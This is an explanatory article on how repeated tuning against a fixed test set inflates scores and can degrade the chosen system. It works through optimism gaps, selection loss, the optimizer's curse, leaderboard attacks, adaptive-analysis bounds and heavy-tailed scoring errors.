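# Does repeated tuning against a fixed test set degrade generalisation? How to measure it

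## What does it mean to overfit a test set by tuning against it?

Machine learning researchers usually judge a system by its score on a test set, a fixed collection of items with known answers. Developers also score many versions of a system on the same test set and keep the one that does best. People call the resulting problem *overfitting the test set*. The phrase has at least three meanings, and readers need to know which one a study measured to judge how serious the problem is.

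Suppose a developer wants a language model to answer customer questions correctly, and has 500 questions with agreed answers. She writes three prompts (instructions sent to the model with each question) and tests each one on all 500 questions. The best prompt gets 380 right, so she reports an accuracy of 76%. The same prompt will probably do somewhat worse on the next 500 questions, even though she counted correctly and the model has never seen the answers.

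She wants to know the prompt's *population score*, the average score it would get over all the questions that the same source could produce. Nobody can compute that, so she estimates it from her sample of 500 questions. *Dive into Deep Learning*, a textbook by Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2021), gives the standard result that, for a classifier fixed in advance, the score on randomly drawn test items is an unbiased estimate, meaning that its errors average out to zero over many draws. The estimate from a single draw can still be off, with a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{0.25/n}$, where $n$ is the *test-set size* (the number of items). With 500 questions, a typical error is about two points in either direction.

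This depends on the predictor being fixed in advance. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that a score on held-out data is valid because the predictor is independent of those data, and that a well-known way to lose this independence is to test many predictors and report only the best. Each of the three prompts, taken alone, got an unbiased score, but a developer who picks the top scorer is selecting both for a good prompt and for one that happens to suit these particular questions.

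In symbols, let $P_i$ be the population score of candidate $i$ and $S_i$ its score on the 500 questions, and let $w$ be the candidate with the highest $S_i$. For a list of candidates fixed beforehand,

$$\mathbb{E}[S_w] \;\ge\; \max_i P_i \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[P_w].$$

The left-hand inequality holds because the top score is never lower than the score of the truly best candidate, whose score on average equals its real performance. The right-hand inequality holds because the winner's real performance cannot exceed the best candidate's. So the winner's score is on average at least as high as its real performance, and strictly higher whenever chance can change which candidate wins. The size of the gap depends on the number of questions and prompts.

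### Training, validation and test data

The textbook safeguard against this is to split the data into three sets. The developer fits the model on a training set, compares versions of it on a validation set, and scores the final version on a previously unused test set. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, quoted in Hardt and Recht's *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (2021), advise keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. Hardt and Recht also quote Duda and Hart's 1973 warning about "training on the testing data", in which designers repeatedly refine a classifier after testing it on the same samples, and often nobody notices the problem until new samples arrive.

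Most test sets are reused, because collecting fresh data takes money and labour. According to Hardt and Recht, popular test sets are often used for tens of thousands of evaluations. They repeat a story that researchers in the 1980s speech-recognition programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, at first objected to two tests a year but later began to evaluate themselves every hour.

Researchers sometimes have to tune and report on the same labelled split because a benchmark's organisers withhold the official test answers. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) collects examples. The validation split serves as the test set for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the development split does for GLUE, a group of language-understanding tasks. The official example code for PyTorch, a widely used programming library, scores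 the model on the validation split after every pass through the training data and keeps the best version. The code for the image models DeiT, BEiT and MAE labels that split "test". The developers of the language model RoBERTa kept the version with the highest validation accuracy on GLUE and reported its score on the same split. Zhang and colleagues admit in their own textbook that its experiments have no true test sets and that the accuracies it reports are really validation accuracies.

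A set's name is therefore a poor guide to whether its scores are biased, which depends on how people used the set. A *visible set* is any fixed set of items whose scores guide tuning, whether a paper calls it a validation, development, search or test set. *Fresh items* come from the same source but played no part in tuning, so a score on them is an unbiased estimate of the population score. A developer who saves some fresh items for one final test gets an unbiased score for her chosen prompt, but the test does not correct her choice if luck on the visible set led her to a weaker prompt.

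### Wrong numbers, wrong choices and real decline

A wrong score and a wrong choice of candidate should have separate names. The *tuning budget*, $k$, is the number of candidates the developer scores on the visible set before choosing one.

- The *optimism gap* is the chosen system's score on the visible set minus its population score, $S_w - P_w$.
- The *selection loss* is the population score of the best candidate tried minus that of the candidate chosen, $\max_i P_i - P_w$.
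- *Absolute degradation* is a fall in $P_w$ as $k$ grows. The developer keeps tuning and ends up with a system that does worse on fresh items than the one she would have had if she had stopped earlier.

Here are invented numbers for the three prompts. A real developer would see only the middle column.

| Prompt | Score on the visible set (500 questions) | Population score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 68% | 69% |
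| B | 71% | 70% |
| C | 76% | 72% |

She picks C. Its reported score is too high by an optimism gap of four points, which is large compared with the differences between the prompts. The improvement is overstated too, since C appears to beat A by eight points but really beats it by three. The selection loss is zero because C is the best of the three. There is also no absolute degradation. If she tried the prompts in the order A, B, C, tuning raised the population score of her current favourite from 69% to 70% to 72%.

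Now change one entry and let B's population score be 73%. She still picks C, and the optimism gap is still four points, but the selection loss is now one point. Whether she also suffered absolute degradation depends on the order. With A, B, C her favourite's population score runs 69%, 73%, 72%, so the third prompt did harm. With A, C, B it runs 69%, 72%, 72% and never falls. (A single dip like this is just bad luck. The claim that further tuning makes systems worse is a claim about the average over many repetitions.)

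Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, draw nearly the same distinctions for hyperparameters, the settings that control how a model trains. They work with error rates, so lower is better. Their "meta-overfitting" is the optimism gap, and their "test regret" is the selection loss. Their "overtuning" is how much worse the current setting is than the best one the search had previously selected. They caution that tuning can be worthwhile even when overtuning occurs. Suppose one procedure tries a single setting, which has a true error of 35%. Another tries ten, at some point selects a setting with a true error of 20%, and finishes with one at 22%. The second procedure has overtuned by two percentage points, but its final setting is still much better than the first procedure's.

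They also argue that the optimism gap is not the main concern in a search, since validation scores serve mainly to rank the settings, and a gap of the same size for every setting doesn't change the ranking. That seems right for someone choosing between settings, but someone who reads "76%" in a paper and plans around it is still relying on an inflated score.

Authors use "overfitting" for all of this. Zhang and colleagues start with the original sense, which is fitting the training data more closely than the underlying population. Fregonara and colleagues open with a definition that covers an inflated estimate, distorted rankings and the deployment of the wrong model. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) looked for overfitting in over one hundred Kaggle competitions. They compared results on a holdout set that competitors queried repeatedly with results on a test set that the organisers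 used once, which comes closest to the optimism gap.

Evidence for one of the three is not generally evidence for the others, though some implications hold in one direction. If the chosen system has got worse, an earlier candidate was better, so the selection loss is at least as large as the fall. For candidates fixed beforehand, the inequalities above also imply that the average selection loss cannot exceed the average optimism gap. But a study can find inflated scores without showing that anyone chose badly, or find bad choices without showing that people would have done better to stop early.

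### How information from the test set gets into the system

The developer wrote all three prompts before she saw a score. This is *non-adaptive tuning*, where all the candidates are chosen before any results come in. Random search, which tries hyperparameter settings drawn at random, is another example. In *adaptive tuning*, later candidates depend on earlier scores on the visible set. If she sees that C did best and writes a fourth prompt, D, as a variation on C, she has started tuning adaptively. Most tuning by hand is adaptive, as are automated methods such as Bayesian optimisation, which uses past scores to decide what to try next.

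Dwork and colleagues point out that an analyst can easily correct for the number of tries when the list of candidates is known and independent of the held-out data. The same correction does not cover adaptive choices. If the developer had planned to write D regardless of C's score, D's score would be an unbiased estimate. But she wrote D because C did well on these 500 questions, so even before D is scored, it may have inherited whatever suited C to them by luck. Hardt and Recht note that the $k$-th candidate an analyst chooses can incorporate at least $k-1$ bits of information about how the earlier ones performed.

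Picking the best candidate from a fixed list is enough to produce an optimism gap, even when the tuning is not adaptive. Fregonara and colleagues call the quantity they measure "adaptive overfitting". The term can mislead, because their candidates came from random search, which is non-adaptive. They acknowledge that methods which reuse earlier results could produce larger gaps.

Tuning against scores also differs from training on the test items. A score on 500 questions is one of 501 possible numbers, so it carries at most about nine bits of information, whereas training on the questions exposes every answer. Fregonara and colleagues found that models trained directly on the test items reached between 98.9% and 100% accuracy on those items. In their test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, choosing among 30 random settings by test score instead of validation score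 added less than 0.2 of a percentage point. Enough scores can still reveal the answers, and Zhang and colleagues ask as an exercise how many evaluations it takes to leak a whole test set. About 500 are enough for 500 yes-or-no questions, because changing one answer at a time shows whether each change raises or lowers the score.

Two other things can make a visible score differ from a later score, even without tuning. *Contamination* means that test items or their answers were in the model's training data. It can raise the score because the model may recall answers it could not have worked out.

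*Distribution shift* means that the new items differ in kind or difficulty from the visible ones. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a classifier that learned cats and dogs from photographs has to sort cartoons. Scores then change even without overfitting, so a drop on new items is not enough to show that tuning caused it.

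## How much can choosing by score inflate the score?

Suppose the developer with 500 questions tries ten prompts instead of three, and all ten have a population score of 70%. Their scores on her 500 questions will still differ by chance, and she will report the highest. The winner's lead is entirely luck, so this is the easiest case for calculating the optimism gap.

### Equally good candidates

The visible score of a prompt with population score $p$ has mean $p$ and standard error

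$$s = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For $p = 0.7$ and $n = 500$ this is 2.05 percentage points. With hundreds of questions the score is close to normally distributed, so candidate $i$ scores approximately $S_i = p + sZ_i$, where $Z_i$ is a draw from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Picking the highest score means picking the largest $Z_i$. If the candidates' errors are independent, the average optimism gap is therefore

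$$\mathbb{E}[S_w] - p = s\,m_k, \qquad m_k = \mathbb{E}[\max(Z_1, \dots, Z_k)].$$

The multiplier $m_k$ depends only on the number of candidates. It is 0.56 for two and 0.85 for three. The blog post *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives an exact integral for the average of any ranked draw, which for the largest of $k$ becomes

$$m_k = k\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\Phi(x)^{k-1}\varphi(x)\,dx,$$

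where $\varphi$ is the normal density and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a draw falls below $x$. The factor $\Phi(x)^{k-1}$ is the chance that the other $k-1$ draws all fall below $x$, and the $k$ in front is there because any of the draws could be the largest. For a calculator, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, offer the approximation $(0.2069\ln\ln k + 0.942)^4$.

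A simple upper bound shows how the multiplier grows. For any $\lambda > 0$,

$$e^{\lambda m_k} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda \max_i Z_i}\right] \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda Z_i}\right] = k\,e^{\lambda^2/2}.$$

The first step is Jensen's inequality, and the second holds because the largest of several positive numbers cannot exceed their sum. Taking logarithms gives $m_k \le \ln k/\lambda + \lambda/2$. The right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda = \sqrt{2\ln k}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2\ln k}$. So the gap is at most $s\sqrt{2\ln k}$.

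For prompts that all have a population score of 70%, the gaps are as follows.

| Candidates tried ($k$) | Multiplier $m_k$ | Upper bound $\sqrt{2\ln k}$ | Gap with 500 questions | Gap with 5,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 3.2 points | 1.0 point |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 5.1 points | 1.6 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 6.6 points | 2.1 points |

The normal approximation makes the 6.6 about a tenth of a point too high. Trying a hundred times as many prompts only about doubles the gap, while using ten times as many questions divides it by about three. A developer who tries 1,000 equally good prompts on 500 questions and reports the best score will report about 77% for a system whose true accuracy is 70%.

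She is also unlikely to avoid the gap by luck. The largest of 100 draws varies much less than a single draw, with a standard deviation of about 0.43. With 100 prompts, the gap is therefore 5.1 points, give or take 0.9, whereas the error in one prompt's score is zero, give or take two points.

Independence is the least realistic assumption here. A confusingly worded question will defeat most of her prompts, and an easy one will defeat none. To allow for this, split each prompt's luck into a part $C$ that all the prompts share and a part $E_i$ of its own:

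$$S_i = p + s\left(\sqrt{r}\,C + \sqrt{1-r}\,E_i\right).$$

All of these are standard normal draws, and $r$ is the correlation between the errors of any two prompts. The shared part raises or lowers every score together. It cannot affect which prompt wins, and it averages out to zero, so the only luck the developer selects for is the prompts' own. The gap becomes

$$s\,\sqrt{1-r}\;m_k.$$

A correlation of $r = 0.75$ halves every gap in the table. The developer can estimate $r$ from her records, because two prompts with the same population score $p$ disagree (one right, the other wrong) on a fraction $2p(1-p)(1-r)$ of the questions. At $p = 0.7$ that is 42% of the questions if the errors are independent and 10.5% if $r = 0.75$. A hundred light rewordings of one prompt will disagree on very few questions, so choosing among them inflates the score much less than choosing among a hundred unrelated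 prompts. Real models also share many errors, which is one reason the gaps researchers measure tend to be smaller than those in the table.

### Candidates that differ in quality

Developers try many prompts because they expect some to be better than others. Suppose the prompts' population scores are again normally distributed, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $t$, and the visible scores add independent noise with standard deviation $s$. Visible scores then have variance $t^2 + s^2$, of which only $t^2$ comes from real differences in quality.

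How much of the winner's lead over the average prompt is real? The covariance between a prompt's population score and its visible score is $t^2$, so the best prediction of the first from the second is

$$\mathbb{E}[P_i \mid S_i] = \mu + \frac{t^2}{t^2+s^2}\,(S_i - \mu).$$

The developer chose the winner by its visible score alone, so knowing that it won gives her no information about its quality beyond that score, and the same formula applies. On average, the winner keeps a fraction $t^2/(t^2+s^2)$ of its apparent lead on fresh items. This fraction is called the *surviving share*.

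With 500 questions and scores near 70%, $s^2$ is about 4.2 in squared percentage points. If the prompts really differ by about one point ($t = 1$), the surviving share is $1/5.2$, or 19%. If they differ by about three points, it is $9/13.2$, or 68%. So the same test set can be quite good for comparing different approaches but nearly useless for comparing small rewordings.

The winner's average apparent lead is $m_k\sqrt{t^2+s^2}$, which makes it possible to fill in the other quantities. For 100 prompts on 500 questions with independent errors, in percentage points:

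| Real spread ($t$) | Apparent lead over the average prompt | Real lead | Optimism gap | Selection loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1 | 0 | 5.1 | 0 |
| 1 | 5.7 | 1.1 | 4.6 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 9.1 | 6.2 | 2.9 | 1.3 |

The optimism gap is largest when the prompts are equally good, in which case choosing any of them does no harm. A large gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the search led to a worse choice of system, since there may have been no better prompt to find.

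Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that when people pick the option with the highest estimated value, it turns out worse than estimated on average, even if each estimate is unbiased. Some of the paper's simulation results were wrong, but the corrected numbers in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) still show less disappointment when the options' true values lie further apart. The gap column above falls for the same reason. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand, using a hierarchical Bayesian model that also estimates the spread of the options. The surviving share is the simplest version of that adjustment.

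To use the formula, the developer can roughly estimate $t$ from the variance of her prompts' visible scores minus the noise variance. If the prompts' errors overlap, only $(1-r)s^2$ of the noise affects their ranking, and this replaces $s^2$ in both the subtraction and the surviving share. With $t = 1$ and $r = 0.75$, the share rises from 19% to 49%. The calculation goes wrong if one candidate differs in kind from the others. A prompt that fixes an output-format error might score fifteen points above the rest, and nearly all of that lead would be real, but the formula would still shrink it.

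### Overfitting in model selection

The noise $s$ is also central to the best-known machine learning paper on this problem, Cawley and Talbot's *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (2010). They split the squared error of a score used to choose hyperparameters into bias (how far off the score is on average) and variance (how much it depends on which items were sampled). Researchers had often recommended scoring methods because they were nearly unbiased. Cawley and Talbot argue that low variance matters at least as much for selection, because a constant error leaves the ranking unchanged, while noise can give a poor setting the best score.

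They showed this with a synthetic classification problem, for which they could generate unlimited fresh items. The points came from four overlapping clusters, two per class, so even a perfect classifier would get about 12.4% of them wrong. Their classifier, kernel ridge regression, has one hyperparameter that controls how strongly it smooths its predictions and one or more that control how far each training example's influence reaches. In one experiment, they trained it on a fixed set of 256 points and chose two hyperparameters by the error on a small validation set, repeating the choice with 100 different validation sets. With 64 items per validation set, the procedure usually worked, but some chosen models were severely underfitted and others severely overfitted. With 256 items, which halves the standard error, the chosen settings clustered more tightly around the best ones and fewer outcomes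 were bad.

Their definition of "over-fitting in model selection" is stricter than an optimism gap. It means continuing to improve the visible score after performance on fresh items has started to decline, so it corresponds to absolute degradation. They found this too when they generated 1,000 datasets of 64 points each and tuned the classifier on each dataset with an optimiser that minimised the cross-validation error. (Cross-validation splits the training data into parts and scores each part with a model trained on the others, so the training items also serve as the visible set.) The average cross-validation error fell throughout the search, while the average error on fresh items fell for about 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose.

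Results on real data were similar. On thirteen standard benchmarks, Cawley and Talbot compared a simple version of the classifier, which has a single reach hyperparameter, with a flexible version, which has a separate one for every input feature. The flexible version includes the simple one as a special case, so with perfect tuning it could never do worse. But it was significantly better on only one benchmark, and the simple version was significantly better on most. On eight of the thirteen, the flexible version had the better average cross-validation score and the worse average test error. The most extreme case was the heart-disease data, with 170 training examples and 13 features, where the extra hyperparameters improved the cross-validation criterion from 42.6 to 37.0 (lower is better) but raised the test error from 16.7% to 22.8%. This is strong evidence that tuning led to worse choices,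 since the search included the better option. However, it comes from very small datasets, where $s$ is large.

Some researchers tune once on all their data, then use cross-validation with the chosen settings to estimate the error. To measure how much this inflates scores, Cawley and Talbot also compared it with repeating the tuning inside every fold, so that the items used for scoring played no part in the choice. Tuning once gave a lower error on all thirteen benchmarks, by between 0.02 and 1.19 percentage points, with only two hyperparameters to tune. This inflation is smaller than the gaps for 500 questions above, but it can exceed the differences that researchers try to detect. On the breast-cancer data, where the inflation was 1.19 points, the three classifiers that Cawley and Talbot compared under a fair procedure had error rates within about a quarter of a point of one another.

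The inflation matters more because it affects some methods more than others. Many earlier studies had tuned on only the first five of a benchmark's 100 train–test splits and used the median settings for all 100. When Cawley and Talbot applied this shortcut to kernel ridge regression alone, the method appeared statistically superior to two rivals it had previously tied with. The shortcut favoured the noisiest selection methods most. The advantage remained when they repeated the comparison on synthetic data with no overlap between tuning and test items, so reusing test items does not explain all of the inflation from careless tuning. The shortcut also hides the damage that noisy selection does, because the median of five searches is steadier than the single search a real user would run.

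### A high score from random guesses

The formula $s\,m_k$ applies when a developer picks one winner from a list she could have written in advance. The gap can become much larger if she builds new candidates from the scores she has seen. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), a study of machine learning competition leaderboards, describes a simple way to do this, called a boosting attack. The version below adds one refinement that makes the attack slightly stronger and the algebra cleaner.

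Suppose coin flips decide the correct answers to $n$ yes-or-no questions, regardless of the questions' content. Every system then has a population score of 50%. A competitor who knows none of the answers does the following.

1. She fills in $k$ complete answer sheets at random and submits each one for a score.
2. If a sheet scores below 50%, she flips every answer on it. A sheet that got 49% now gets 51%.
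3. She makes a final sheet by majority vote, answering each question the way most of the $k$ adjusted sheets answer it.

To see how well the final sheet scores, write yes as $+1$ and no as $-1$. Let $y_i$ be the correct answer to question $i$, and $u_{ji}$ the answer on sheet $j$. The average agreement

$$c_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i u_{ji}$$

is twice the sheet's accuracy minus one. For a random sheet it is approximately normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n}$. Flipping the bad sheets replaces $c_j$ by its absolute value, and the average absolute value of a standard normal draw is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8. An adjusted sheet therefore has an average agreement of about $0.8/\sqrt{n}$, which means an accuracy of $\tfrac12 + 0.4/\sqrt{n}$. With 10,000 questions, that is 50.4%.

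Now take a single question and add up the $k$ votes, counting $+1$ for a correct vote and $-1$ for a wrong one. Once the correct answers are fixed, the sheets are independent of one another, so the total has mean $0.8k/\sqrt{n}$ and standard deviation close to $\sqrt{k}$. The vote is correct when the total is positive. For large $k$ the total is close to normal, and the probability of this is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.8\,k/\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{k}}\right) = \Phi\!\left(0.8\sqrt{k/n}\right).$$

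This is the expected accuracy of the final sheet on the visible questions. With 500 sheets, it is about 57% for 10,000 questions and 71% for 1,000 questions. If the competitor instead submitted the best of her 500 random sheets, the formula for equally good candidates would give about 51.5% and 55%. The vote scores higher because it combines a small amount of luck from every sheet instead of relying on the luck of one. The sheets' errors are independent, so much of the noise cancels out while the small advantages add up.

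The final sheet has an expected accuracy of 50% on fresh questions, no better than guessing. The competitor's random answers to those questions had no effect on the scores, so flipping some sheets and taking a vote produces another set of random answers. The whole difference of 7 or 21 points is therefore optimism gap.

Blum and Hardt's original procedure discards the sheets that score below chance. About half the sheets remain, so the constant falls from 0.8 to about 0.56. They proved that, with probability at least 2/3, the visible accuracy exceeds one half by an amount of order $\sqrt{k/n}$. This holds even if the organiser rounds the scores, as long as the rounding error is no larger than $1/\sqrt{n}$. The competition site Kaggle rounded to five decimal places at the time, which is far too fine to prevent this inflation. Their simulation used 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined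 the leaderboard score. As the number of submissions grew, the leaderboard score improved, while the error on the other 8,000 labels stayed close to 50%.

The refinement of flipping bad candidates follows an example in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015). An analyst has $n$ records with $d$ attributes that are pure noise, each with a true average of zero. She asks for the sample average of each attribute, then combines the attributes into one score using weights of equal size, each with the same sign as that attribute's sample average. The score's true value is zero, but its expected value on the sample is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\sqrt{d/n}$, which has the same constant of 0.8 and grows in the same way.

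In both examples the analyst adapts only once. The competitor could have filled in all $k$ sheets before submitting any of them, since only the final vote depends on the scores, and she never needs to see the questions. The procedure resembles ordinary practice. Hardt and Recht call it "overfitting by ensembling" because competitors commonly combine their better-scoring models by vote. Such models usually have some real merit, and their combination often has more, so the final score would mix real improvement with accumulated luck, and nobody could separate the two from the visible set.

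### The two growth rates

For candidates fixed in advance, the largest error in any of their scores grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\log k/n}$. A standard argument, which Blum and Hardt give as their starting point, shows why. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that one candidate's score is off by more than $\varepsilon$ to $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$, and the chance that this happens to at least one of $k$ candidates is at most $k$ times as large:

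$$\Pr\left(\text{some } |S_i - P_i| > \varepsilon\right) \;\le\; 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives 10.3 points for 1,000 candidates on 500 questions. This is larger than the 6.6 points in the first table because it is a 95% guarantee instead of an average and holds for any population scores. The bound holds if the items are independent draws from the source, the score on each item lies between 0 and 1, and nobody used the visible set to create the candidates. The candidates don't have to be equally good, and their errors don't have to be independent. Blum and Hardt also prove that no other way of calculating the scores can improve on this rate in general, even for fixed candidates.

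When candidates may depend on earlier scores, the worst-case error is proportional to $\sqrt{k/n}$, up to a logarithmic factor. The majority vote shows that the error can be this large, and Hardt and Recht explain why it cannot be much larger. Suppose the analyst's strategy, the rule by which she reacts to each possible score, is fixed. Her first score on $n$ yes-or-no questions can take $n+1$ values, so there are at most $n+1$ possible second candidates, at most $(n+1)^2$ possible third candidates, and so on. Anyone who knew the strategy could list every candidate it might produce before the organiser drew the test set. The argument for fixed candidates then applies to this longer list, which has at most $(n+1)^k$ entries, so $\log k$ becomes $k\log(n+1)$. The assumptions about the items stay the same, but the analyst may now use the exact scores however she likes.

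Choosing candidates adaptively weakens the guarantee considerably, even when there are few of them. With 500 questions, the 95% guarantee is 7.7 points for ten fixed candidates and 26 points for ten adaptive ones, which is too weak to be much use. According to Dwork and colleagues, keeping every plain average accurate requires the number of items to grow with the logarithm of the number of queries if the analyst fixes the queries in advance, and in direct proportion to that number if she adapts them.

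For coin-flip answers and 10,000 questions, the two ways of using random sheets inflate the visible score by these amounts:

| Sheets scored ($k$) | Submit the best sheet | Submit the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 points | 1.0 point |
| 100 | 1.3 points | 3.2 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 10.0 points |
| 10,000 | 1.9 points | 28.8 points |

The two columns hardly differ at ten tries. After that, the left-hand column almost stops growing, while the right-hand column roughly triples with each tenfold increase in tries until it nears its ceiling.

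The right-hand column shows how much somebody could inflate a score by deliberately exploiting the test scores, with hundreds of unrelated candidates and a final step designed to combine their chance gains. It is not a forecast of what happens when people tune. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, point out that if the pessimistic rate were typical of practice, held-out test sets would be much less useful than they have proved to be. They show that the worst case is milder when each question has many possible answers, and add that analysts usually start with a system that is much better than guessing. For such a system, they suggest treating $n$ as the number of items whose answers are still in doubt.

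Suppose a competitor answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and knows which ones they are, but can only guess at the other 400. She leaves the 600 unchanged and runs the majority vote on the rest. With 500 submissions, her expected accuracy on the 400 rises from 50% to about 81%. Her visible score rises from 80% to about 93%, an inflation of 12 to 13 points instead of 21.

Most adaptive tuning falls between the two columns. A developer who rewrites her best prompt after each score violates the assumption behind the slower rate, so that rate is not guaranteed to hold for her. The faster rate still gives an upper bound on the inflation in her score, but with a few hundred questions and a few dozen tries, the bound is too high to be useful. The actual inflation depends on how much her rewrites responded to quirks of these particular questions, and she would need fresh questions to measure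 it.

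## When does further tuning make the chosen system worse on fresh items?

When prompts differ in quality and the noise is normal, trying more of them increases the optimism gap but also improves the winner on average. Suppose the developer's prompts have population scores spread normally around 70% with a standard deviation of three points, and her 500 questions add two points of independent noise. The surviving share is then 69%, so the winner's expected scores are

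$$\text{visible: } 70 + 3.6\,m_k, \qquad \text{population: } 70 + 2.5\,m_k,$$

where $m_k$ is again the average of the largest of $k$ standard normal draws. Both scores rise with every extra prompt. Between 10 prompts and 1,000, the optimism gap doubles from 1.7 to 3.6 points, but the winner's population score also climbs, from 73.8% to 78.1%. If she stopped at ten because the growing gap worried her, she would give up about four points of real accuracy.

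### Why ordinary luck does no harm

This does not depend on the prompts' quality being normally distributed. Suppose population scores have any density $f(p)$ and the noise is normal with standard deviation $s$. Among prompts with visible score $x$, those with population score $p$ appear in proportion to $f(p)\,e^{-(x-p)^2/2s^2}$. Differentiating the average of $p$ under these weights gives

$$\frac{d}{dx}\,\mathbb{E}[P \mid S = x] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(P \mid S = x)}{s^2} \;\ge\; 0.$$

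A higher visible score therefore never predicts a worse prompt, and choosing from a larger pool doesn't make the winner worse on average. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves the same for any noise that is independent of quality and has a log-concave density, a class that includes the normal and other thin-tailed distributions.

They also give a condition that covers every kind of error. Rank all the candidates a source could produce by visible score, from $u = 0$ at the bottom to $u = 1$ at the top, and let $Q(u)$ be the average population score at rank $u$. If the developer draws $k$ candidates independently, one more candidate changes the winner's expected population score by

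$$\int_0^1 u^k\,(1-u)\,dQ(u).$$

The factor $u^k$ is the chance that the first $k$ candidates all rank below $u$, and $1-u$ is the chance that the new one ranks above it. The new candidate changes the result only if it beats the current winner, and the change is the difference in $Q$ between their ranks. So the winner can get worse only if $Q$ slopes downwards somewhere, and for large $k$ only the slope near the top matters. With 64 candidates, the winner comes from the top 1% of ranks almost half the time.

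### A scoring bug

A rare fault in the scoring can produce such a slope. Keep the same prompts and noise, but suppose that 1% of candidates trigger a bug that gives them a perfect visible score, when a correct scorer would give them 50%. A buggy candidate wins whenever there is one in the pool, so the winner's expected population score is

$$0.99^k\,(70 + 2.5\,m_k) + (1 - 0.99^k)\times 50.$$

| Candidates tried ($k$) | Chance that the pool contains the bug | Winner's visible score | Winner's population score | Population score without the bug |
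|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 75.5% | 71.8% | 72.9% |
| 10 | 10% | 77.9% | 71.6% | 73.8% |
| 30 | 26% | 83.3% | 68.6% | 75.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 92.3% | 59.6% | 76.3% |
| 300 | 95% | 99.0% | 51.3% | 77.2% |

Averaged over many developers, the population score peaks at about six candidates. Beyond about 22, picking a prompt at random would give a better population score, even though the visible score is still rising. With 100 candidates, an individual developer ends up with either a good prompt that scores about 76% or a broken one that scores 50%.

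More questions would hardly help. An unlimited number would remove the noise but not the bug, and would raise the population score at $k = 100$ only from 59.6% to 60.1%. A perfect score might make her suspicious, but a bug that produced a score of 85% would do almost as much damage, because prompts unaffected by the bug very rarely score that high. Fresh questions would expose the bug only if a different scorer marked them, or if the fault lay in the original question file.

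The damage appears later when the bug is rarer. If one candidate in 1,000 has the bug, the peak moves from about six tries to about 40. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that a defect confined to the top fraction $\delta$ of ranks has little effect until the number of candidates approaches $1/\delta$. Steady improvement in a score over 50 tries is therefore weak evidence about what will happen over 5,000.

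Such bugs do occur in automated searches. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) lists implementation errors that inflate validation scores as one of the problems with AI research agents.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The bug is an extreme case of a heavy-tailed error, in which very large errors are uncommon but much more common than under a normal distribution. The tail affects how strongly a high visible score $x$ favours a candidate whose population score is 76 over one whose population score is 70.

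With normal noise of two points, the ratio of the two likelihoods is $e^{1.5(x-73)}$, which is about 90 at $x = 76$ and keeps growing. With Laplace noise, whose density falls exponentially with the size of the error, the ratio levels off (at about 20 if the scale is two points). But if the density falls as the fourth power of the error's size, the ratio is

$$\left(\frac{x-70}{x-76}\right)^4,$$

which is 6.6 at $x = 86$ and 2.4 at $x = 100$. If scores could rise without limit, it would approach 1. An extreme score would then be almost equally likely from either candidate, so choosing by it would be no better than choosing at random.

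Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general result. Write the visible score as $S = P + X$, where $X$ is the error. Suppose that $X$ is independent of $P$, that $X$ is subexponential (when two draws have a very large sum, one huge draw is usually responsible), and that the tail of $P$ is sufficiently lighter than the tail of $X$. Then

$$\lim_{x\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[P \mid S \ge x] = \mathbb{E}[P].$$

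If the error in the score is heavy-tailed, selecting for ever higher scores eventually yields only average quality. If the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper bound, expected quality grows without limit. The first effect is named after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being useful once people make it a target.

"Catastrophic" is a little misleading here, since the chosen system ends up no worse than a random candidate. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Even so, a developer who tunes past the peak until performance returns to the average ends up with a worse system than if they had stopped near the peak.

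Gui and colleagues simulated this with up to 512 candidates and errors from Student's $t$ distribution, whose tails are heavier when it has fewer degrees of freedom. With six or fewer degrees of freedom, the winner's quality always rose and then fell as the number of candidates grew. With 30, it was still rising at 512 candidates, although in theory it must eventually fall. The predicted decline can therefore start only after more candidates than any realistic search would try.

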